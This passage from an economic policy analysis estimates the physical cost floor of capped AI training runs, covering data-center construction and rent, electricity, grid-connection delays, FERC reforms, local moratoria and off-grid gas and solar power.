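| Construction cost per MW | Facility, 10^24 FLOP | Facility and electricity, 10^24 FLOP | Facility and electricity, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1 million (mainland China, mid-range) | $106,000 | $187,000 | $19 million |
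| $8.9 million (lowest in U.S. and Canada) | $133,000 | $214,000 | $21 million |
| $11.3 million (global average) | $169,000 | $250,000 | $25 million |
| $15.2 million (Tokyo) | $227,000 | $308,000 | $31 million |
| $23.3 million (highest in U.S. and Canada) | $348,000 | $429,000 | $43 million |

Every row uses the American electricity price of 8.34 cents to show the effect of construction alone. The North American limits come from Cushman & Wakefield.

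A separate model gives similar results. McKinsey divided the estimated lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt, liquid-cooled AI data center, excluding computing equipment, by the energy the site uses. The cost came to about $200 per megawatt-hour in China's main centers of demand and almost $380 in London. At those rates, the reference run's 970 megawatt-hours would cost $194,000 to $369,000.

McKinsey's breakdown also shows that the makeup of the floor varies by country. In China, utilities are 55% of the cost, or around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the American calculation above, electricity is a third of the total and the building is the rest. McKinsey adds that weaker chips can cancel China's cost advantage, because they use more energy for the same computation. A late entrant whose free chips needed twice the power per FLOP would have a floor twice as high.

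The result also depends on what is assumed to be free. If only the processors were free, the developer would still have to buy the rest of each server. Based on the ratio between bare chips and complete servers that Cottier and colleagues found, those parts would cost about $250,000 for the run, as much as the facility and electricity together. Altman's prediction goes further. If automation made buildings nearly free too, only the $81,000 for electricity would remain.

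With maintenance and staff included, the run costs about $940,000, and would cost about $290,000 if the computing equipment were free. Falling chip prices can therefore cut the cost of a run on this hardware by a factor of at most about three.

Rising construction costs would narrow the gap further. If the price of H100s halved every two and a half years for a decade, with no gain in efficiency, the hardware cost of the run would fall from $650,000 to about $40,000. If construction costs kept rising by 7% a year over the same decade, the facility cost would rise from $169,000 to about $330,000. With other costs unchanged, the whole run would still cost nearly $500,000. Assuming no gain in efficiency favors the view that there is a floor, because much of the real gain in price-performance comes from chips that do more work per watt.

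A cost floor also has to be high to keep anyone out. At 10^24 FLOP the floor is $290,000, which is less than many companies pay for a few engineers, so physical costs do little to protect a cap at that level. At 10^26 FLOP it is $29 million, which would stop most small firms and university departments but hardly any governments.

### Renting and building

These figures apply to an owner who pays for 100 days' use of a building and finds other uses for it for the rest of its life, and few late entrants are in that position.

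A developer with its own chips can rent space and power in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. CBRE's *State of the Market* for the second half of 2025 puts the average asking rent in the main American markets at $196.25 per kilowatt a month for 250 to 500 kilowatts, the range that includes the reference run. Rents in that range rose another 4.3% in the first half of 2026, to about $205. At that rate, renting 0.42 megawatts for 100 days would cost $282,000. Electricity, which tenants have usually paid for separately, would bring the total to $363,000.

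That rent is two-thirds more than the owner's $169,000. Some of the difference pays for staff, maintenance and taxes, and some is profit. McKinsey estimates that landlords earn 13–18% a year on their equity from large leases and 20–25% from smaller ones.

Scarcity has raised rents too. Rents fell until 2021 but have since risen from about $120 to about $195 per kilowatt a month, according to CBRE figures in WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more* (2026). That is a rise of more than 60%, while JLL's average construction cost rose 39% between 2020 and 2025. Only 1.4% of the space in CBRE's main markets was vacant in mid-2026. If builders caught up with demand, rents could fall again without any change in physical costs, so the cost floor is less reliable for tenants than for owners.

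A newcomer also can't count on a 100-day lease. Large tenants normally sign for years, and CBRE reports that landlords increasingly prefer tenants with strong credit. Three years' rent on the same space would be $3.1 million. A growing number of landlords also charge for a minimum amount of power, between 60% and 85% of what the tenant has reserved. Under an 85% minimum, a tenant whose equipment averages 71% of its reserved power, the rate in Epoch AI's model, would pay for about a fifth more electricity than it used.

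A new builder has to fund the whole facility at the start. At the global average cost per megawatt, a 0.42-megawatt facility costs $4.7 million, or 28 times the run's share of the building cost. The average comes from much larger sites, so a small one might cost more per megawatt, or less if the developer put the servers in a shipping container.

| Developer with free computing equipment | 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
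|---|---|---|
| Owner with empty space | $81,000 | $8 million |
| Tenant, 100 days | $363,000 | $30–34 million |
| Tenant, three-year lease | $3.2 million | $250–290 million |
| New builder | $4.8 million | $480 million |

The table shows the rent or construction cost each developer must commit to, plus electricity for the run. For the larger run, it uses the rent that CBRE's *Colocation Insights* reports for large tenants in Northern Virginia, $160–185 per kilowatt a month. Only 10.8 megawatts were available there, about a quarter of what the run would need.

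The floor is therefore lowest for a party that already has a suitable building. It has paid for the walls and transformers, and if the space would otherwise stand empty, a training run costs it only electricity and upkeep. Rising construction costs make entry more expensive for everyone else. The Information expects a similar split among American companies, with higher costs favoring cash-rich technology giants over startups that are still losing money.

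A developer can reduce the upfront cost of the facility by training on fewer chips for longer. Spreading the reference run over a year, on 79 chips, cuts that cost from $4.7 million to $1.3 million. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it falls from $474 million to about $130 million. The building cost attributed to the run stays the same, because the developer uses a smaller building for longer.

Spreading a run over a longer period saves a tenant less. A year-long version of the small run would rent space in the market for smaller customers, where McKinsey puts rents at $200 to $380 per kilowatt a month. The space would cost between $276,000 and $524,000.

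A data center also keeps most of its value after the training run ends. With vacancy at 1.4%, an owner in a major American market could probably lease or sell the site. A government that builds in a country with few other customers for the space may have to charge the full construction cost to its first run.

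## The view that waiting for power is the real limit

A late entrant that can pay for a building and its electricity may still wait years for the electricity. Some analysts conclude that working connections to enough power are scarce and that the price of the power hardly matters. Their main evidence is a ten-country model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, published in June 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The model puts a price on time to power, which is the time from a project's approval until its first chips are running.

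### The Carnegie model

The model describes a 100-megawatt site that a large cloud company builds from scratch, fills with Nvidia GB200 systems and pays for out of its own profits. For each year, the team subtracts the cost of hardware, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from what the site could earn by renting out its chips. The team does this for twelve years, with new chips every four, then adds a resale value of eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. It discounts future sums at 6% a year after inflation, so $1 million that arrives a year late counts as about $943,000. The total, called the site's life-cycle value, is roughly $10 billion in the United States.

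At $10 an hour for a new GB200 chip, with chips busy 70% of the time, a full site would initially earn nearly $200 million a month in revenue. That could later fall to tens of millions a month as newer chips reach the market.

In the model, an American project takes 24 months to start its first chips, the average of 30 months for a site that waits for the grid and 18 months for one that begins with on-site generation. In Epoch AI's records of large American sites, the averages were 25 and 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues chose longer times because queues have grown and because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. Their estimates for the other nine countries run from 22 to 42 months and rest on fewer examples. The model adds another year for every site to reach full capacity.

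| Change to the American site | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of 1 year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of 6 months | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Delay of 3 months | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
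| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

The one-year loss is less than twice the six-month loss because the model works in whole years, and a slightly longer delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, but one more year of delay would drop it to fifth.

Discounting explains almost all of the one-year loss. Moving a $10 billion project back by a year at 6% costs

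$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = about $566 million

which is close to the $543 million in the table. The cost of a delay is therefore roughly proportional to the profit that the owner expects, and an owner who expected only to break even would lose almost nothing.

That profit depends heavily on the price of compute. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds when revenue falls, a 15% lower price would cut the value to about $7.5 billion and the cost of a one-year delay to about $405 million, less than the cost of doubled electricity prices. The assumed $10 is slightly below $10.50, the lowest public rate for a GB200 in May 2026, but customers with long contracts usually pay less than public rates. The finding that delay matters more than electricity prices may hold only while demand for compute is strong.

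Phillips-Robins and colleagues give two further reasons why companies want to avoid delay. A developer that has borrowed money pays interest while the site earns nothing. And a company that gets its compute sooner can train better models earlier, which bring in customers and help build the next models.

### How a site gets its connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a specific site. A request costs little in many regions, so developers often submit speculative ones, or several for one project. Industry insiders described developers dropping two-thirds of data-center requests once utilities asked for payment, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

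The utility or regional grid operator then simulates the grid with the new load to find lines and substations that it would overload. This study takes about nine months in regions with a set procedure, and the large number of new requests is making it longer, according to the law firm White & Case in *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. The result for one project can depend on whether the projects ahead of it go forward, so speculative requests slow down the real ones behind them. In Northern Virginia, the wait for power can reach seven years.

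If the study finds an overload, the utility has to reinforce the grid before it can supply the full load. New transmission lines need the agreement of several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The United States built an average of 700 miles of new lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

A new substation also needs large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Delivery in North America took one year before the COVID-19 pandemic and now takes more than two years on average, and up to five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame the delays on a shortage of skilled labor, the industry's history of boom and bust, and uncertainty over tariffs on Chinese parts.

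The region also needs enough power plants, which have to wait for their own grid connections. In 2024, a new American plant of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval of its connection and another 35 months to start operating. The second stage took 11 months for plants completed in 2007. Texas connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country, because its grid operator lets plants connect before all the upgrades are complete and cuts their output when lines are full.

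Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these delays "the result of policy choices". That describes the delays from studies and queues better than the wait for transformers, because a government can shorten a study by changing a rule, while transformer factories need time to expand.

### Federal rules and regional grids

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity grid in the United States, tried to speed up the process in 2026. On June 18, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to the operator PJM, defines a large load as a new customer at a single site that draws at least 50 megawatts at its peak and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition excludes sites that share a connection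 with a power plant.

FERC wants studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests elsewhere and meet stricter requirements as a study proceeds. They would also have to guarantee a minimum payment toward grid costs, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades to serve a data center that never opens. Cutting a nine-month study to three months would save half a year, worth $353 million to the owner of Carnegie's model site, but would not shorten the wait for a transformer.

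Another FERC proposal could help a late entrant more. Under it, grid operators would offer interim service during upgrades, and new services for customers that can cut their use when the grid is under strain. Utilities build for peak demand, so most grids have spare capacity most of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers reduced their demand 1% of the time. An AI developer could do this more easily than a cloud company, because it can pause a training run without switching off customers' services. Pausing for 1% of the time would add about a day to a 100-day run.

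PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, has the most at stake. Its region includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. FERC cites a forecast that PJM's peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers. One Ohio utility expects its peak demand to nearly triple by 2032.

PJM's attempts to adapt have had mixed success. In June, FERC approved a fast track for up to ten requests a year from power plants of at least 250 megawatts that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). In October, it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large loads first if they had no matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection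 plan*).

Five grid operators filed reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, which is at least four times as long as FERC's target for studying a load alone. Others concentrated on clearer costs, flexible loads, and customers that bring their own generating capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's combined queue would slow down both power plants and customers.

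Some of the demand behind these queues may never appear. PJM had planned a backstop purchase of 6,800 megawatts of generating capacity for data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, as Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). PJM has no queue of its own for loads and depends on utilities to report expected demand. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) describes new guidelines for judging how likely each project is to go ahead. If many of the projects are speculative, better screening could free up capacity without new lines or plants.

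The federal reforms would also not cover many capped runs. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs only 42 megawatts, below FERC's 50-megawatt threshold. The Department of Energy originally proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts, which would have covered such a run. A late entrant below the threshold deals with its utility under existing local rules.

### Local moratoria and lawsuits

A site with a grid connection still needs permission to build, and American towns and counties increasingly refuse it. Giella reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026) that voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. They passed 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

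In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters supported a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, with a zoning certificate from December 2025. It says it had spent more than $42 million. Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued the city, arguing that a new law can't cancel its existing permits. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data center despite new zoning rules because the developers had applied before the rules changed.

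Other places have adopted moratoria, which are temporary bans. Developers across the country have challenged them in federal court as violations of due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. The results so far point in different directions:

- **Nashville, Tennessee:** A federal court largely dismissed a developer's suit against the city's moratorium in October 2026, as Akers reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*.
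- **Logan County, Illinois:** The county's own state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which reopened the way for a $5 billion project, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.
- **Gibraltar, Michigan:** A developer sued over a one-year moratorium in August 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

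The Gibraltar project would draw 100 megawatts, according to *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026). Carnegie's model site is the same size, and losing a year there costs more than $500 million, which helps explain why developers go to court. Such delays add to Carnegie's 24 months, which start only when a project has its main permits.

Local bans mostly move projects elsewhere. They limit a country's total capacity only if enough places adopt them, and they affect small sites less. Trenton's limit of 25 megawatts would allow the reference run at any reasonable speed. It would also allow a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year, which needs about 11 megawatts.

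### Chips without power

The most quoted evidence for this view comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. On a podcast with Sam Altman in November 2025, he said his problem was a lack of power and of buildings close to it, and that he could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as TechRadar reported. The fuller quotation in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) shows that he was short of "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. A Wall Street analyst similarly told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for a GPU will find customers, whatever the power costs.

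However, Microsoft's shortage was partly its own doing. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that the company had significantly cut back its data-center construction about a year earlier, so the shortage doesn't show that nobody could get power in time.

Idle chips may also be less common than the remark suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delayed project has often spent little on them. They expect this to change if operators commit to fixed chip deliveries years in advance.

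### China's surplus of electricity

If power is the real limit, China should have an advantage because it has the most power to spare. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. It also approved almost 100 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2024. Its government can override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly make, and they warn that the balance will shift if construction slows in democracies while China accelerates.

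The same study shows why China's power surplus has not been decisive. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, while China had 14%. China's production of AI chips was probably only 1–4% of the American level that year, and the study projects 1–2% for 2026. American companies have more chips than they can quickly connect to power, whereas Chinese companies lack the chips to use all the power available to them. Extra electricity will help China little until it can make or import more chips, although it makes older, less efficient chips more useful.

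The importance of China's surplus electricity would also depend on the size of any cap on training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, so China would not be starting late under that limit. The surplus would matter more under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a training run of that size needs far more power.

### Delay for a state that wants one model

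Most of Carnegie's $543 million is the cost of receiving profits a year late. A state that wants to train one permitted model for its own use has no such profits, so it loses a year of time instead.

A year's delay matters little to some states. A government that wants a model for its schools and hospitals can keep using foreign ones while it waits, but one that fears a rival's military use of AI may find the same delay unacceptable. Carnegie's figure of 24 months for an American project is six times the notice that Finke recommends for leaving a treaty. Treaty members would therefore usually have far more warning than that, but a notice period has to cover the fastest case.

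A cap also reduces the advantage of being first. Under a cap, a company that gets its compute early can improve its methods and run more copies of its model, but it can't go on to train larger models. A company that enters two years later can still train at the same limit, using whatever methods others have published in the meantime.

Waiting for power costs such a state money only if it has already spent some. A facility for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days costs $474 million at the global average construction cost. If it sat finished but without power for a year, the cost of capital at Carnegie's 6% would be about $28 million, nearly as much as the run itself would cost if the chips were free. A state that orders its chips last can gain from a delay. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, waiting a year cuts the hardware cost of the reference run by about 24%,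 or more than $150,000.

A state can also avoid the queue by training slowly on power it already has. A state that would have to wait 30 months for a 42-megawatt connection and then train for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP could finish just as soon by starting today on about 4 megawatts. For 10^24 FLOP, it would need only about 40 kilowatts, so a queue for large connections is hardly an obstacle to anyone with the chips.

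The Carnegie timings apply most directly to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a year-long run of that size on H100s would draw about 110 megawatts, close to the size of the model site. A country without such a site would wait around two to three and a half years for its first chips to run, then another year for full capacity. Later runs could use the same connection, so the wait for power can delay a country's entry by several years but can't prevent it.

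## The view that money can buy power quickly

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI argues that American developers can pay for electricity from sources other than the grid, so a long wait for a grid connection matters less to them. AI chips in a frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips will also pay extra to get them running. Epoch AI therefore expects power shortages to delay construction by months, not years.

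The ten-to-one ratio is consistent with the shares in Epoch AI's later model of a one-gigawatt site. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of the reference run by only 17%.

Epoch AI also disputes the common view that America's power supply has stayed flat because regulation has made the country unable to build. Real electricity prices have barely changed in twenty years. Epoch AI infers that Americans didn't want much more power, and that developers still have easy ways to add supply because nobody needed them before.

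### The sums for 2030

Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030, but tests its argument against a higher figure of 100 gigawatts. One hundred gigawatts is about a tenth of the country's peak capacity, or four times California's average use. Reaching it in four or five years would mean growth of 2–3% a year, a rate the United States last had around the 1980s.

| Source | Starting figure | Usable amount |
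|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | More than 100 GW of new plants by 2030 | About 80 GW at times of peak demand |
| Solar | 200 GW of new panels in five years | About 40 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76–126 GW of room on the existing grid | The same, if the estimate is right |

The usable amounts add up to nearly 200 gigawatts even at the low end, which leaves room for large shortfalls. Other customers will take much of the gas and solar power, but if AI got half of each and flexible demand delivered half of its lower estimate, the total would still be 98 gigawatts.

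The gas figure also depends on factory output. GE Vernova, the largest American turbine maker, planned to build 20 gigawatts a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028. Germany's Siemens Energy planned 22 gigawatts a year, rising to more than 30. Together they could make over 200 gigawatts by 2030, but they sell worldwide. American customers provide 20–40% of the major manufacturers' revenue, and a similar share of the turbines would come to 40–80 gigawatts.

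### Gas turbines at the data center

A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and releases its hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. According to Epoch AI, smaller simple-cycle units take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, while large combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48. Many of the quicker units are aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines. In a handful of American examples, aeroderivatives cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants.

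*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models off-grid power for H100 sites across the continental United States. In eastern Colorado, a small gas plant of 10 to 20 megawatts produces electricity at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost falls by about 15 cents at the largest sizes. Fuel accounts for only about 9 cents of the small plant's cost, so cheap gas would not make it competitive with the grid.

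They are also less optimistic about timing than Epoch AI. They allow 36 months for turbine delivery, based on the fastest schedule any manufacturer has reported, and about four years for the whole project. Quoted waits for turbines run from four to seven years. Epoch AI's figure of 18 to 24 months is realistic only for a buyer who can find a turbine available early.

Such a buyer can afford to pay a lot for quick power. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of turbines costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $168 million, slightly less than a three-month delay would. Doubling the price of gas costs only $20 million. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, had endorsed an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American turbine orders. At that price, the 42 megawatts needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost $105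 million. The same run needs about $900 million of chips and a $474 million facility.

However, bidding more won't get a developer a turbine if the factory has no time to build it. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies could buy places in the queue from other customers. That would help one developer by delaying someone else's power plant, and it would work less well if many late entrants tried it at once.

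### Solar panels and batteries

An off-grid solar site, or microgrid, combines solar panels with batteries and often has gas generators for long cloudy periods. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can build one in 24 months. Kyle Baranko and four co-authors popularized the idea of using these sites for AI. Their article in North American Clean Energy, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, gives a best case of 12 to 18 months if approvals are quick and different parts of the work proceed in parallel.

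These sites need a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a design that supplies 500 megawatts continuously, enough for about 360,000 H100s. It gets 90% of its energy from solar and 10% from gas. The solar panels cover 19.7 square miles, nearly the area of Manhattan. The batteries cover 0.12 square miles and the gas generators 0.04.

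Reinhardt notes that many locations go about 18 hours a day without enough sun. Supplying 500 megawatts through those hours would take 9 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about 38 of the standard 240-megawatt-hour battery systems that Newkirk and colleagues use. At the same ratios, the 42-megawatt run would need about 1.7 square miles of panels and 760 megawatt-hours of storage. The reference run, at 0.42 megawatts, would need 11 acres of panels and less than 8 megawatt-hours of storage.

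Weather has a large effect on the cost of solar power. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets almost the same sunlight over a year. Electricity costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in California, because the system has to be large enough for its worst run of cloudy days. Those prices are for panels and batteries alone, at a site that runs 99% of the time. Baranko and colleagues include some gas in their design, and estimate that a 90% solar system costs only 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour more than gas alone.

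Keeping a site entirely on direct current also lowers the cost, in West Texas from 33 to 27 cents. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so such a site can leave out much of the equipment that converts to and from the alternating current used by the grid. But some of the safety equipment for such a system is not yet on the market, so an early builder might save less.

Seasonal changes in solar output are a further problem for the largest sites. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing summer energy as hydrogen in underground salt caverns. For a one-gigawatt site, this would save an estimated $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone.

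Accepting interruptions to a training run avoids some of these costs. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising uptime from 90% to 99% saves the owner computation worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who sells computing time would usually pay for the higher uptime. A state that wants one model could instead build a smaller power system and, at 90% uptime, finish a 100-day run in about 111 days.

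In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center that ran this way, and he warned that control software for large sites did not yet exist. The cloud company Crusoe had by then started up a small off-grid system with the battery recycler Redwood Materials, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

Despite the high price per kilowatt-hour, Newkirk and colleagues conclude that solar is usually the cheapest option once the value of time is included. They calculate

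adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + operation + value of lost computing) / energy delivered

with all sums discounted to the present. Each H100 loses $2.40 for every hour that it waits for power. On this basis, all-direct-current solar wins in 85% of American locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar would win in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

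The result depends on counting the chips' full rental price as a cost throughout construction, as if the owner had already bought them. A developer who orders chips near the end of construction loses only the profit the chips would have earned. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when lost time is valued at $1.61 per chip-hour, so for a developer who values it at less, the grid is cheaper in at least half of the country.

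### Power that the grid can spare most of the time

A developer can also stay on the existing grid and offer flexible demand, as under the services FERC has proposed. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much new load the grid could then take. It uses nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid regions, which together serve 95% of America's peak load, and treats each region's highest summer and winter peaks as its limits.

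They then added a constant new load to every hour of the record. Whenever the total exceeded the seasonal limit, they assumed that the new customers would cut back by the excess:

curtailment rate = energy above the limit / (new load × hours in the year)

They increased the new load until this rate reached a chosen level. The regions had room for 76 gigawatts at a rate of 0.25% and 126 gigawatts at 1%. The regions had this much room because the average region uses only 53% of its peak demand over a year.

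The 0.25% is a share of energy, not time. Cuts would happen in about 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours on average, but in 88% of those hours the new customers would keep at least half of their power. If all 85 hours fell within a 100-day training run, and the developer stopped training completely during each cut, the run would finish three and a half days late. A site with batteries or generators might not have to stop at all.

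Norris and colleagues caution that their figures do not accurately estimate what the grid can take. They did not model transmission lines, so a region may have spare power that cannot reach a particular site. They did not check whether power plants could change their output quickly enough. They also ignored the reserve capacity that grid operators keep above past peaks, but that omission makes the estimate too low.

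Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried this at a similar scale. The Texas grid operator has registered more than 750 megawatts of flexible computing load, and Google has agreed to reduce its demand at sites in Indiana and Tennessee. These cases are stronger evidence for the idea at a single site than for a national total of 76 gigawatts.

| Source of power | Cost per kWh | Time to operation | Electricity for the reference run |
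|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid service | 8 cents | 2.5–5 years | $81,000 |
| Small gas plant | 25–30 cents | 18–24 months (Epoch AI) or about 4 years (Newkirk and colleagues) | $240,000–290,000 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Roughly 10–15 cents | 3–4 years | $100,000–150,000 |
| Solar and batteries | 21–61 cents | 2 years | $200,000–590,000 |
| Rented generators | Over 30 cents | Months, if available | Over $290,000 |

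The grid connection times come from Newkirk and colleagues, who used the queue for new power plants as a stand-in for the queue for data centers. Baranko and his co-authors provide the price of rented generators, which they describe as scarce.

### Memphis and Abilene

The fastest example is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. It rented gas generation before it had a full grid connection and set up turbines before it had permits. It also bought a gas plant overseas and took it apart for shipping. By 2025, the site reportedly drew 280 megawatts.

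The turbines that helped xAI build so quickly reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed them. Ostrovsky points out that many data centers are far from dense populations or use existing grids, so the harm isn't inevitable. But a company that waits for permits and fits pollution controls would probably take longer than xAI's 122 days. A government could speed up its own permits, but its citizens would still be exposed to the exhaust.

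OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, also relies on natural gas. It received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December, it was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the site at 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026, with six more American Stargate sites under construction.

Both sites exceed the roughly 110 megawatts that a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP would draw on H100s.

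Sites of a gigawatt or more are harder to supply in these ways. Small turbines are expensive at that size, and a solar site would need about 39 square miles of panels, based on Reinhardt's figures. Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data center that planned to run mainly on solar. It responds that OpenAI and Oracle found several suitable locations within about a year, and that developers could split a training run across sites if such locations can't be found.

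### The forecast after one year

Gas turbines have become much harder to get since Epoch AI published its essay. GE Vernova's order book then extended into 2028. By July 2026, the company was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

GE Vernova's turbine orders and reservations rose from 62 gigawatts at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 83 at the end of the year, 100 in March 2026 and 116 in June. In the second quarter, the company shipped 3 gigawatts and signed agreements for another 20, according to Jaffe (2026). It would need nearly six years to deliver all 116 gigawatts at its target of 20 gigawatts a year, and almost ten at the rate it shipped in the second quarter. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of large turbines on order.

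Not all of these orders are for AI, and some buyers may give up their reservations. But a newcomer who wants a large new turbine now has to wait years, a delay that Epoch AI considered unlikely for the industry as a whole.

The biggest developers have kept growing anyway. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of computing equipment at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That trend includes sites planned through 2028, so it is partly a forecast.

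Other projects are running late. Up to half of the data-center capacity due in 2026 could be delayed, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) attributes holdups to slow permits and shortages of equipment and labor. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the chip company SambaNova is selling air-cooled racks for existing telecom and colocation sites because new data centers take too long to build.

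These delays have several causes, so not all of them are evidence against a forecast about power. One year is too short to rule out delays of several years. So far, the forecast has held for the best-funded American developers, but it looks doubtful for anyone who joins the queue for turbines today.

Prices give some evidence that chips are scarcer than power. At $31,000, an H100 costs about $22,000 more than its share of a cluster's manufacturing cost. The turbine capacity to run it costs about $3,600, at $2,500 per kilowatt. Even if the turbine's entire price were due to scarcity, it would be only about a sixth of the chip's markup. The comparison is rough, because the markup also pays for Nvidia's research and reflects its lack of close competitors. China offers clearer evidence, because its companies have spare electricity and too few advanced chips. In the United States, the shortage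 varies by company, and Microsoft has reported having too little power for its chips.

### Buyers with less money

Expensive electricity alone would not exclude many smaller buyers. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a training run of either 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP would cost just over a fifth more than on grid power.

Access to equipment is less equal. A technology giant can reserve turbines years ahead, order them in bulk and offer the manufacturer repeat business. A manufacturer with a full order book has little reason to favor a customer who wants one small plant. Smaller gas plants also produce more expensive electricity and have to use the less efficient simple-cycle design. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, combined-cycle plants become worthwhile only above about 180 megawatts, in regions where gas is expensive.

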